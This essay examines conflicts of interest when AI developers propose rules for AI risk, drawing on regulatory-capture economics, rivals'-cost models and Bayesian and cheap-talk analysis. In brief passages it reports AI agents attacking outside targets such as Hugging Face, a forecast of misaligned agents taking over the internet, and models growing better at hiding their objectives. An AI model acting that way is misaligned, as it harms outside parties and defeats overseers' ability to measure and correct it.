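# Conflicts of interest when AI developers propose policy remedies for AI risks

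## Conflicts of interest and the remedies AI developers propose

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that their own AI models were dangerous and asked for rules to govern them. Both American companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable and called for global standards. Four days later the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain, in a report that ABC News published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

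The report's tentative explanation was that the companies wanted political influence before the US midterm elections and money from planned stock listings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety protocols. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. These replies address whether the companies are sincere, but a company can want regulation for years and still prefer the kind that suits it. However, the report's evidence consists of timing and motive, and does not show that either company changed a proposal for gain.

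### What a conflict of interest is

Medicine has developed the idea of a conflict of interest in the most detail, because drug and device companies pay many of the doctors and researchers who judge their products. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter in a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine, gives the standard definition: a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as a patient's welfare or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends, and most are legitimate within limits. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition, not necessarily because it corrupts more.

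On this definition, a person can have a conflict of interest without being swayed by the secondary interest, so identifying a conflict is not a judgment of their character. In law, likewise, a trustee who buys property from the trust has a conflict even if the price is fair. Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, rejects the complaint that nobody agrees on what the term means and says that law and public policy settled its meaning long ago.

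People accused of a conflict of interest tend to answer that money would never influence them, or that critics should judge the decision and ignore the finances. The National Academies chapter answers both defenses. Outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Money can also influence people without their noticing. Most people affected by a decision lack the knowledge to judge it, and those who have the knowledge may find the error only after the damage is done. The second answer applies with some force to AI, because some of the harms under discussion would be irreversible.

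The medical concept of a conflict of interest fits AI companies imperfectly. A company that gives policy advice owes the public no duty comparable to a doctor's professional duty to a patient, and its directors answer to shareholders. The difference is somewhat smaller for Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, because that legal form lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against returns. But the concept still applies when an executive advises a government on how to keep people safe, because public safety is the primary interest in that role and profit is a secondary one.

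Taken at face value, some of the dilemmas that developers describe are clashes between two public goods, which the medical literature calls conflicts of obligation rather than conflicts of interest. Amodei, for example, writes that building AI too fast is reckless, and that refusing to build it withholds its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. But continuing to build it is also the profitable choice.

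### The interests in play

AI developers' most obvious interest is the cost of compliance. In its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns investors that the rules it supports would also apply to it and could slow its growth. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the passage at length. But compliance may cost some developers more than others. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei wants the government to make everyone do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

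Liability may matter more. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could cause losses greater than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company facing that risk has a reason to prefer rules that define its duties in advance over rules that make it pay for whatever harm follows.

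Large AI companies may also have an interest in keeping out rivals. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that they were building "a wall or a moat" with safety as the stated reason (*Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The barrier he describes comes more from money and chips than from law, because a company that looks like the safest bet attracts investors and gets deals for computing power while smaller competitors go without. This is his interpretation of the market, and he gives no figures for it.

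One case of rivalry involves open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lansing recounts a Politico report that Anthropic quietly promoted a bill that would let the government block a model's release if there were an imminent risk of its killing more than 50 people. Such a rule affects open-weight developers more, because they cannot withdraw a published model if a danger appears later, as a company that sells access through its own servers can. That difference may justify stricter treatment of open weights, but stricter treatment also favours Anthropic, which does not publish Claude's weights, and gives developers of open models an equally commercial reason to call the danger exaggerated.

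The press first noticed the developers' interest in fundraising. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and the public version followed on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's essay. The Associated Press wrote that the companies were courting attention just when they needed fresh capital. Anthropic's need was less urgent than that suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so it will need more capital later.

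Companies also want to know what the law will be. During a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration in June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected the two sides to reconcile within 48 hours and quarrel again six weeks later. He said such improvised intervention has a "chilling effect" on research. Unpredictable government action has already affected Anthropic. The Department of War designated the company a national security risk after it refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, and Nolan reports that Anthropic warned the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Such a company might benefit from a statute with published tests even if the tests were expensive.

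A reputation for caution is a business asset for an AI developer, partly because it helps with recruiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of people to whom Anthropic has offered jobs joined because of some responsible practice, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in the same way. He presents this as a benefit to the world because rivals then copy the practice, and it may well be one. He adds that Anthropic has at times given up revenue for its mission.

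The last interest is that of individual employees. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September over the danger of AI and left the industry, and that Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, agreed with him the next day. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe within ten years above 10 percent, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026). These warnings are not obviously insincere. Yet employees at such companies commonly hold shares, and on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's founders and employees can together vote to overrule the trust that the company set up to guard its mission. An employee can sincerely fear the technology and still grow rich from it, so the fear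 alone does not show which rules that employee would find easiest to believe in.

Opponents of regulation have interests too. President Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX". ABC News notes that AI has driven much of recent US economic growth and that Trump's deals with technology firms tie the economy more closely to their success.

### The kinds of remedy

A policy remedy is a law, standard, institution or pledge that someone proposes in response to a risk. Seven kinds come up repeatedly in the debate over frontier AI, and a single bill can combine several.

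- Licensing requires a developer to obtain a government permit before it trains or releases a model above some threshold. The government can refuse the permit or take it away.
- Pre-release testing requires a developer, a public body or an outside laboratory to check a model for dangerous abilities before customers get it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency, already evaluates some companies' models.
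- Audits by third-party evaluators bring in outside organisations to test models or inspect a company's safety practices. Amodei's plan would give evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ongoing access much like an employee's.
- Transparency rules oblige companies to publish their safety plans, test results or accidents, usually without setting a standard that a model must pass. In January 2026 Amodei called such legislation "the right place to start", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.
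- Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal statute of this kind could displace SB 53, the Californian AI safety law that Anthropic endorsed and that took effect in 2026.
- Liability rules decide who pays after harm has happened. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold the industry liable for what its products do.
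- Voluntary commitments are public pledges that no authority can enforce.

The largest recent voluntary commitment is the accord on "super intelligence" that AI companies agreed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts six signatories and lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026), the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would bring the pledge closer to an audit rule.

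The costs of these remedies fall on different parties. A licensing regime makes new entrants pay before they have earned any revenue. Strict liability costs a careful company little unless something goes wrong, in which case the damages could bankrupt it. A company that signs a pledge decides how much to spend on fulfilling it.

### Risk claims and remedy claims

Amodei's September essay contains both risk claims and remedy claims, and a reader can accept one kind without the other. A risk claim is about whether a danger exists and how large it is. Amodei claims that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A remedy claim is about whether a given rule would reduce the danger, and do so better than the alternatives. He claims that embedded evaluators, coordination among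 companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments would provide more time to make the models safe.

Commercial interest can lead a developer to overstate or understate risk. A warning can advertise a product's power, and Trent calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. It can also divert attention. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside present harms such as the military use of AI. But warnings also frighten customers and annoy governments, and a company about to sell shares has reason to present itself as an ordinary business. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays the danger down "quite a lot". Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). That length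 is hard to interpret, because companies list every conceivable danger in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A reader therefore cannot tell from a developer's commercial interest alone whether to adjust its risk claims up or down.

The risk claim also has support beyond the company's word. Amodei bases his claim on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and METR published an investigation of it. His forecast of a captured internet extrapolates from that incident and deserves less weight than the incident itself.

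It is easier to predict how self-interest will influence a developer's claims about remedies. Several rules could address the same danger, and a developer can usually tell which would hurt it least. It can recommend that rule without saying anything false, by leaving out the others. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is a fair argument for coordination, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one, but coordinated pacing is also the remedy a leading company would most like to have.

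Karpf distinguishes Amodei's fear, which he believes is genuine, from the plan, which he describes as a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic. His doubts about embedded evaluators are practical. He notes that bank supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it, and he expects that an evaluator paid a fifth as much as the staff will eventually apply for a job with the company. He overreaches in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, since the September essay calls for governments to require evaluators at every frontier company and Amodei proposed legislation in November. Even so, the question of who pays the evaluators remains. Noah (2026) makes the same distinction as Karpf in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, arguing that Trump is wrong that AI needs no regulation and that the public should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

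### Why governments ask developers at all

Governments that want advice from someone other than AI developers have few options, because developers hold most of the technical knowledge. They train the models, see them months before anyone else does, and keep the records of what went wrong in internal tests. When the UN Security Council was briefed on advanced AI in September, it heard from executives of three AI companies, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). High pay keeps experts at these companies. Karpf reports seeing entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000, which few public agencies could match. Medicine faces a similar dilemma, and the National Academies chapter acknowledges that doctors' ties to industry have helped produce new tests and treatments.

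The developers' knowledge is also limited. Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research, including its safety research, and have become better at concealing their objectives. Nolan reports that the company told investors its ability to measure how well aligned the models are "may decline as a result".

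## How commercial interest can shape a proposed rule

Governments that depend on AI developers for advice need some idea of how commercial interest is likely to bias it. Economists have studied this problem in older industries since the 1970s, and their work suggests that a company can profit by backing either a strict rule that hurts its competitors more than itself or a weak rule that keeps a stricter one from passing.

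### How industries acquire regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. For most of the twentieth century, economists had seen regulation as a well-meaning government's cure for market failures such as monopoly. Stigler treated burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions. In an essay in Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), Sam Peltzman explains that any one rule costs a typical consumer too little to be worth studying, while producers have a lot at stake and are few enough to organise.

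Stigler listed four favours that an industry may seek from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Control over entry is usually worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much, but refiners wanted quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refinery. He predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. A licensing regime for frontier AI would control entry, whatever else it achieved.

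Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railroads mainly over short distances, so he expected lower limits in states where the average rail haul was short, and he found them. But states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as they would have if they had only wanted to protect their highways. Railroads seem to have influenced the rules, along with farmers and the public.

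Large companies do not get everything they want from this process. Stigler found that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. His theory would therefore predict exemptions for small AI developers, even from a legislature that listens closely to the leading companies.

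### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a company gains by making its competitors' business more expensive. They compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss for an uncertain profit after its rivals close. Raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, even if every rival survives, and it may be cheap. They note that a mandatory product standard can exclude competitors at almost no cost to the dominant company.

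Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones that accept the market price. If a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit, they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price at which it can sell its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. That price rise equals:

rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ [1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

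Here ε is the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent), εₛ is the elasticity of the rivals' supply, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. Suppose ε is 0.5, εₛ is 1 and the dominant firm has half the market. A rule that adds $10 to the rivals' marginal cost then raises the price by $5, and the dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than $5.

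A developer that already meets a proposed standard faces almost no new costs, so nearly all of any price increase is profit. But it cannot profit this way if customers can easily go elsewhere. For example, a national rule would do little for the leading American developers if their customers could switch to foreign open-weight models that the rule did not cover.

In *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) applied the model to legislation and found that companies can gain as a group even from a rule that raises their own costs, because the rule can substitute for an agreement among them to cut output. A coordinated slowdown in AI development could conceivably work this way if it let the leading companies spend less on racing each other. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz also point out that a rule can both benefit consumers and enrich producers.

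### A worked example of compliance costs

Many costs of AI safety rules are fixed. A developer must pay for a safety team and an audit whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Suppose a rule costs every developer $30 million a year. That is 0.06 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 15 percent for one with $200 million, which may be more than the smaller company's profit.

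If the small company closes, its customers have to find another supplier. If the large company gains $100 million of those sales and keeps half as profit after the cost of serving them, it earns $50 million. It pays $30 million to comply, so the rule leaves it $20 million better off that year despite the cost of complying. It would break even with $60 million of the lost sales.

Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, proved a general version of this result. In a wide range of models, a company can gain by raising everyone's fixed costs, even if its own rise more than its rivals', provided that a competitor leaves the market and the company's added cost does not exceed its gain from that exit. Raising variable costs typically benefits the company only if its rivals' costs rise by more than its own. When a rival leaves, the remaining companies can take its customers and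 face less price competition. The example above ignores the change in price competition, so it may understate the gain.

In other respects, the example makes the theory look stronger than it is. If two large developers each pay $30 million to comply and split the $100 million in sales, each earns $25 million from those sales and loses $5 million overall. A start-up with patient investors might pay the compliance costs and stay in the market. And $20 million is 0.04 percent of the large company's revenue, so a few weeks' delay to a major release could easily matter more to it. Compliance costs are a convincing motive only when they would remove a rival the company has reason to fear.

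Now suppose the rule exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The small company stays, no customers move, and the large company is $30 million worse off. If the large company supported the rule only to raise its rivals' costs, it should now oppose the rule. The exemption still leaves one advantage to companies that are already large, because a developer that grows past the threshold suddenly owes up to 6 percent of its revenue. Stigler observed that regulation often slows the growth of new firms as well as their entry. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing the duties in.

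### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants a rule for commercial reasons is more likely to get it with allies who want it for moral reasons. Yandle named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell illegal liquor when the bars are shut. Regulators also like the law because it is easy to enforce.

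Yandle went into government expecting to teach regulators economics. He found that many already knew it, and that industry representatives were sometimes afraid he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. He concluded that companies benefit most from regulation when the "solution" to a widespread public concern also brings them money. He later called the theory crude in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

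The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the theory to AI and cast safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison may describe the coalition well, but it does not show whether the advocates are right. Alcohol does harm people, and a bootlegger's support for restricting its sale is not evidence that it is harmless. The roles are also harder to separate in AI, where one person can fill both.

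Opponents of regulation have moral allies as well. An economist who served in several administrations reports in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) that the pattern is universal, although the kind of moral argument that wins varies greatly between administrations. Companies that want light rules for AI can appeal to national security, scientific openness or the need to stay ahead of China. Many people hold those views sincerely and have no financial stake in them.

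### Weak rules that keep out strong ones

A developer can also gain from a rule that harms none of its rivals. Suppose a strict law would cost it $300 million a year and has a 40 percent chance of passing, so the expected cost is $120 million a year. A weak law that costs $30 million a year and cuts that chance to 10 percent would lower the expected total to $60 million. Every developer in the same position gains equally, so competitors can lobby for the weak law together through a trade association.

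A law can be weak in several ways. Its duties may be light, such as publishing a safety plan that the company designs itself. A high threshold for computing power or revenue may exempt most models. Preemption can replace several strict state laws with one mild national law, or with nothing. In Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, critics of a proposed freeze on state AI laws warned that it would disenfranchise the states, and called for binding rules that companies had not drafted. Developers can fairly complain about having to follow many different state laws, but a strong national standard would solve that problem as well as a weak one.

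Limits on liability benefit companies in a different way, by shifting part of the loss from a disaster to the victims or the taxpayer. In Stigler's terms, such a limit is a subsidy. He argued that an industry usually prefers other favours because newcomers can share in a subsidy. That reason does not apply if the limit covers only licensed developers, since newcomers are then excluded.

A weak safety rule may be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard, and then the general-purpose company chooses how safe and how capable to make its system. In the model, weak standards that apply only to the specialists can make the final product less safe across a wide range of assumptions. One plausible reason is that the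 general-purpose company spends less on safety when it knows the specialists must make up the difference. Appropriate standards for both can make the product safer and more capable than it would be without regulation. This is a mathematical model without data from real companies, but it gives a reason to be careful when a developer proposes regulating the uses of AI and not the underlying system.

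### What decides between strict and weak

A profit-seeking company compares a proposed law with the law it expects if the proposal fails. If it expects no law, it will normally oppose regulation unless a strict rule would hurt a rival enough to outweigh its own cost of complying. If a stricter law looks likely, a mild one becomes attractive. Its choice also depends on how much of the proposed standard it already meets and whether it could win customers from weaker competitors. Companies can pursue both strategies in the same bill, using a strict licence requirement to keep out competitors and a limit on damages to protect licence holders.

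Companies do not always follow these incentives. Political scientist Daniel Carpenter points out in the volume by Lancieri and colleagues that the established drug makers with the most to gain from the US drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both hard. Peltzman thinks that industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation because they know how to live with the existing system. While on President Nixon's economic staff in 1970 and 1971, he noticed that even the railroads, which stood to gain from freight deregulation, were not actively lobbying for it. He argues that once a new regime is in place, the industry usually has a large say in how it works. If he is right, developers' influence over the details of AI rules deserves at least as much attention as their support for having rules.

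A theory that can explain both support for a rule and opposition to it may explain nothing. Researchers can avoid this problem by working out each company's costs beforehand and predicting which side it will take. Salop and colleagues propose a related test. If a rule could not plausibly both raise rivals' costs and bring the company a profit, then that motive does not explain the company's support. The company could still have another selfish reason, so ruling out this one does not show that the rule serves the public.

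### How bias can arise without cynicism

Commercial interest can shape a proposed rule without anyone at the company planning it. The simplest way is through motivated reasoning, the tendency to look harder for flaws in conclusions one dislikes. An executive reviewing two draft rules may look harder at the one that would delay the company's next model, and so find six real problems in it and only two in the other.

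Who joins and leaves a company can have the same effect without the company changing anyone's mind. People who think that nobody should build frontier AI rarely apply to companies that build it, and some employees who come to think so leave. The policy team then consists of people who sincerely believe in remedies compatible with the company's survival. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer describes a similar process outside companies, in which industry supports people who already share its convictions and so has no need to pay anyone to change their view.

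A company may also propose a rule requiring what it already does. It has good reasons to do this, since it knows the practice is feasible and a rule would stop competitors, or its own future management, from dropping it. But such a rule also costs the company almost nothing and forces its rivals to catch up, which is the most profitable case in Salop and Scheffman's model. Practices that nobody has tried, and that might reduce the risk further, are less likely to reach the legislature.

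### When influence becomes capture

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes cases where a company persuades a government to adopt a good rule or officials write a bad one on their own. Andrei Shleifer, another contributor to the Stigler volume, argues that ignorance, ideology and narrow official goals produce many bad policies. His example is the European Union's vaccine purchasing, in which officials negotiated low prices and got their doses late.

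The first condition is difficult to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* defines capture more broadly, as a process by which public bodies come to act for corporations instead of people. This definition allows researchers to study influence before a law exists, but it also makes it easier to mistake attempted capture for successful capture.

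Carpenter mainly criticises Stigler's treatment of the second condition. Stigler wrote that one should deduce the intended effects of a policy from its actual effects. On that reasoning, if a rule benefits an industry, the industry must have wanted and obtained it. Carpenter calls this thin evidence. In the case of the drug laws, the companies that the rules favoured had tried to stop them. A rule that matches a developer's wishes therefore does not prove capture. An investigator would also need to show that the developer changed the outcome, for example by comparing drafts from before and after its lobbying.

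Capture can weaken rules as well as tighten them. Carpenter and David Moss call it corrosive capture when, for instance, a captured agency weakens a rule that a legislature intended to protect the public. This is also hard to prove, because it requires establishing what an adequate rule would have been. The medical evidence made that fairly easy for tobacco, but there is no comparable agreement on how much testing is enough for frontier AI.

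### Safety arguments as a means of influence

In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Metcalf argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. The article describes harms that captured safety rules could cause and criticises some of the proposed remedies. This warning is useful, but potential for capture is not evidence that it has happened, and a company can also enrich itself by preventing regulation. Accusations of capture can be self-serving too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations by companies and investors with an interest in weaker rules.

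Yew and Judge (2025) warn in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies could use safety work to avoid binding law. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a larger one. Their best example is the argument that the science of testing AI is too immature for binding rules. Developers rely on such tests for their voluntary "if-then" commitments, which promise specific safeguards if a model reaches a given level of ability. Yet OpenAI described the same science as "nascent" in 2023, and in 2024 Amodei cited its immaturity as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" in response to SB 1047, a Californian safety bill. Yew and Judge argue that funding for more research then makes the voluntary system look rigorous while binding rules are delayed.

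Amodei's point could still be correct. A test may be able to detect a dangerous ability without being able to prove that a model lacks one, and a law that prescribed today's tests could lock in bad ones. Yew and Judge say they do not claim that safety techniques are ineffective, so their case is mostly about what those techniques can be used for. Their case also fits 2024 better than 2026, when Amodei was asking for legislation. One way to judge the argument that tests are too immature is to check whether a company applies it consistently, because tests too unreliable to support a law are also weak grounds for releasing a powerful model.

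### Predictions for each remedy

The table below shows who each remedy can be expected to favour if companies care only about profit. The details of a bill could reverse any of these predictions.

| Remedy | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Established developers that can afford a permit | New entrants, developers of open-weight models |
| Pre-release testing | Developers that already run the tests | Smaller developers, any company in a hurry to release |
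| Third-party audits | Evaluators, developers that already admit them | Developers with little safety staff or much to hide |
| Transparency rules | Developers that already publish their plans | Secretive developers; the public, if disclosure replaces a stronger standard |
| Weak national law with preemption | Developers that sell in every state | Residents of states with stricter laws |
| Strict liability | People whom AI might harm, developers of safer models | Rich developers, which have more to lose in court |
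| Limits on liability | Developers facing very large claims | Victims, taxpayers |
| Voluntary commitments | Signatories, if the pledge delays a law | The public in that case, signatories that keep a costly promise while others break it |
| Exemption for small firms | Small developers | Large developers that hoped to take their customers |

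## What can be inferred from a self-interested proposal

A developer might recommend a rule it would profit from even if the rule were bad, so its recommendation is weaker evidence that the rule is good. One can calculate how much weaker using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information.

### How far a recommendation should move a listener

Suppose a legislator thinks a proposed remedy has a 50 percent chance of being good, meaning that it would reduce the danger and do so better than the alternatives. Then an adviser recommends it. Let p be the legislator's starting probability, g the chance that this adviser would recommend a good remedy, and h the chance that the same adviser would recommend a bad one. The new probability is:

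(g × p) ÷ [g × p + h × (1 − p)]

A proposed remedy might start with a 50 percent chance of being good. If a competent expert with nothing at stake would recommend it 80 percent of the time if it is good and 20 percent if it is bad, that expert's recommendation raises the chance that it is good to 80 percent. A developer that would profit from the remedy might also recommend it 80 percent of the time if it is good, but 60 percent if it is bad, because the company makes money either way. Its recommendation raises the chance only to 57 percent. A developer that would lose money from the remedy seldom proposes it, perhaps 30 percent of the time if it is good and 3 percent if it is bad, so its recommendation raises the chance to 91 percent.

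| Adviser | Recommends it if good | Recommends it if bad | Probability after a recommendation | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Developer that would profit | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Developer that would lose | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

The percentages are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI company. The result depends on the ratio of g to h, which is 4 for the expert, 1.33 for the developer that profits and 10 for the one that loses. If the legislator had started at 20 percent, the three recommendations would have raised the probability to 50, 25 and 71 percent.

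A recommendation from a developer that would profit is weak evidence that the remedy is good. It would be evidence against the remedy only if the developer were more likely to recommend a bad remedy than a good one. If the developer backed every profitable rule regardless of merit, its recommendation would have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was no evidence either way, and the legislator could ignore it. If a developer does not recommend a rule that would make it money, that is a reason to doubt the rule. But its silence about a rule that would cost it money means little, since companies rarely campaign against their own interests.

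The 91 percent figure holds only if the legislator knows which rules hurt the developer. A rule that looks expensive may pay for itself by driving out rivals. If there is an even chance that the developer secretly profits from a rule that appears to hurt it, its recommendation raises the probability only to 64 percent.

Agreement between companies can also mislead. If two developers that stand to profit reached their views independently, their recommendations would raise the legislator's probability to 64 percent. If both followed the same commercial interest, the second recommendation would add nothing and the probability would stay at 57 percent.

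### When a mild proposal counts against itself

In one common case, a self-interested recommendation is evidence for the opposite conclusion. Suppose a government is choosing between a mild rule, under which developers publish their own safety plans, and a strong one, under which outside inspectors can stop a release. Each developer knows roughly what inspectors would find. Suppose also that developers with serious problems propose the mild rule 90 percent of the time, while those without them propose it 60 percent of the time because they still dislike delay. A developer's proposal of the mild rule is then evidence that it has serious problems, which is a reason to choose the strong rule.

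If the government initially put the probability of serious problems at 50 percent, the developer's mild proposal should raise it to 60 percent. The case for inspection is then stronger than it was before the proposal. If the developer had asked for inspection instead, the probability would have fallen to 20 percent.

A developer's request for a mild rule suggests that it has something to hide only if the developer knows something the government does not, and that knowledge affects its request. If a company would ask for the mild rule whatever inspectors might find, its request reveals nothing about what they would find. Honest reasons for caution about regulation also weaken the inference. In 2024, for instance, a developer with nothing to hide could have agreed with Amodei that tests of AI models were too immature for a prescriptive law.

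### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A speaker knows a fact and sends a message about it, and a listener then takes an action that affects them both. If the two want somewhat different actions, the speaker will not reveal the exact fact, and at best the listener learns which of several ranges it falls in. The message can be more precise when their preferences are closer.

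For AI policy, let s be how strict a rule public safety requires, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The government wants a rule of strictness s. The developer knows s but wants a rule of s − b, where b measures the conflict of interest. If the government believed exact figures, the developer would understate s by b, so exact figures are not credible. Rough messages can be. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture notes, works through a version with equally simple preferences. It follows from his equations that the developer can send N distinct, believable messages only if:

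2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

If b is 0.1, the developer calls for a strict rule when s, the need for strictness, is above 0.7 and a light one when it is below 0.7. The government responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.85 or 0.35. When s is 0.7, the developer would like 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie. A call for a strict rule is much more precise than a call for a light one, because it places s within a range of 0.3 rather than 0.7. Together, the two messages remove nearly two-thirds of the government's uncertainty, measured as variance. But if b is 0.25 or more, no message is believable.

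A biased speaker can sometimes be credible about comparisons. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods, and the buyer wants at most one. The seller gains equally from either sale, so it has no reason to lie about which good is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both sides better off. Similarly, a developer that wanted some rule to pass, but did not care which, could give credible advice about which rule is better. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, since even a slight preference between the goods could determine what the seller says. Developers usually have a stronger preference than that when choosing between a mild rule and a strong one.

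The model fits AI badly in two respects. It assumes that the government knows the direction and size of the developer's bias, but the same developer might gain from a strict rule that burdens its competitors or from a weak one that prevents something worse for it. The model also assumes that the developer knows s, but nobody knows how strict the rules for frontier AI need to be, so a developer can sincerely propose the wrong rule.

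Some statements are also harder to make falsely than others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and statements that a speaker cannot make falsely at the other. A chief executive's social media post is close to the cheap-talk end. A prospectus is further from it, because investors can sue over false statements in it.

### Evidence that a listener can check

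A sceptical listener can learn a great deal from a speaker who can hide facts but cannot lie about them. In Paul Milgrom's 1981 model, which Zwikstra summarises in a master's thesis, a salesman reports the most favourable information about a product and the buyer is suspicious of whatever the salesman leaves out.

Suppose AI developers have safety-test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, which they can publish or conceal. Customers at first assume that a developer with no published score is average, at 50, so every developer above 50 publishes. Those still silent then average 25, so developers above 25 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developers have a reason to stay silent.

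Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision-maker can rely on information from people with a stake in the decision. A decision-maker who understands those people's strategies, their preferences and the relevant variables may get all the relevant information even without competition between them. Without that knowledge, competition is generally not enough, although sufficiently opposed interests can help. Most legislators probably lack this knowledge, since few know which tests an AI company could have run.

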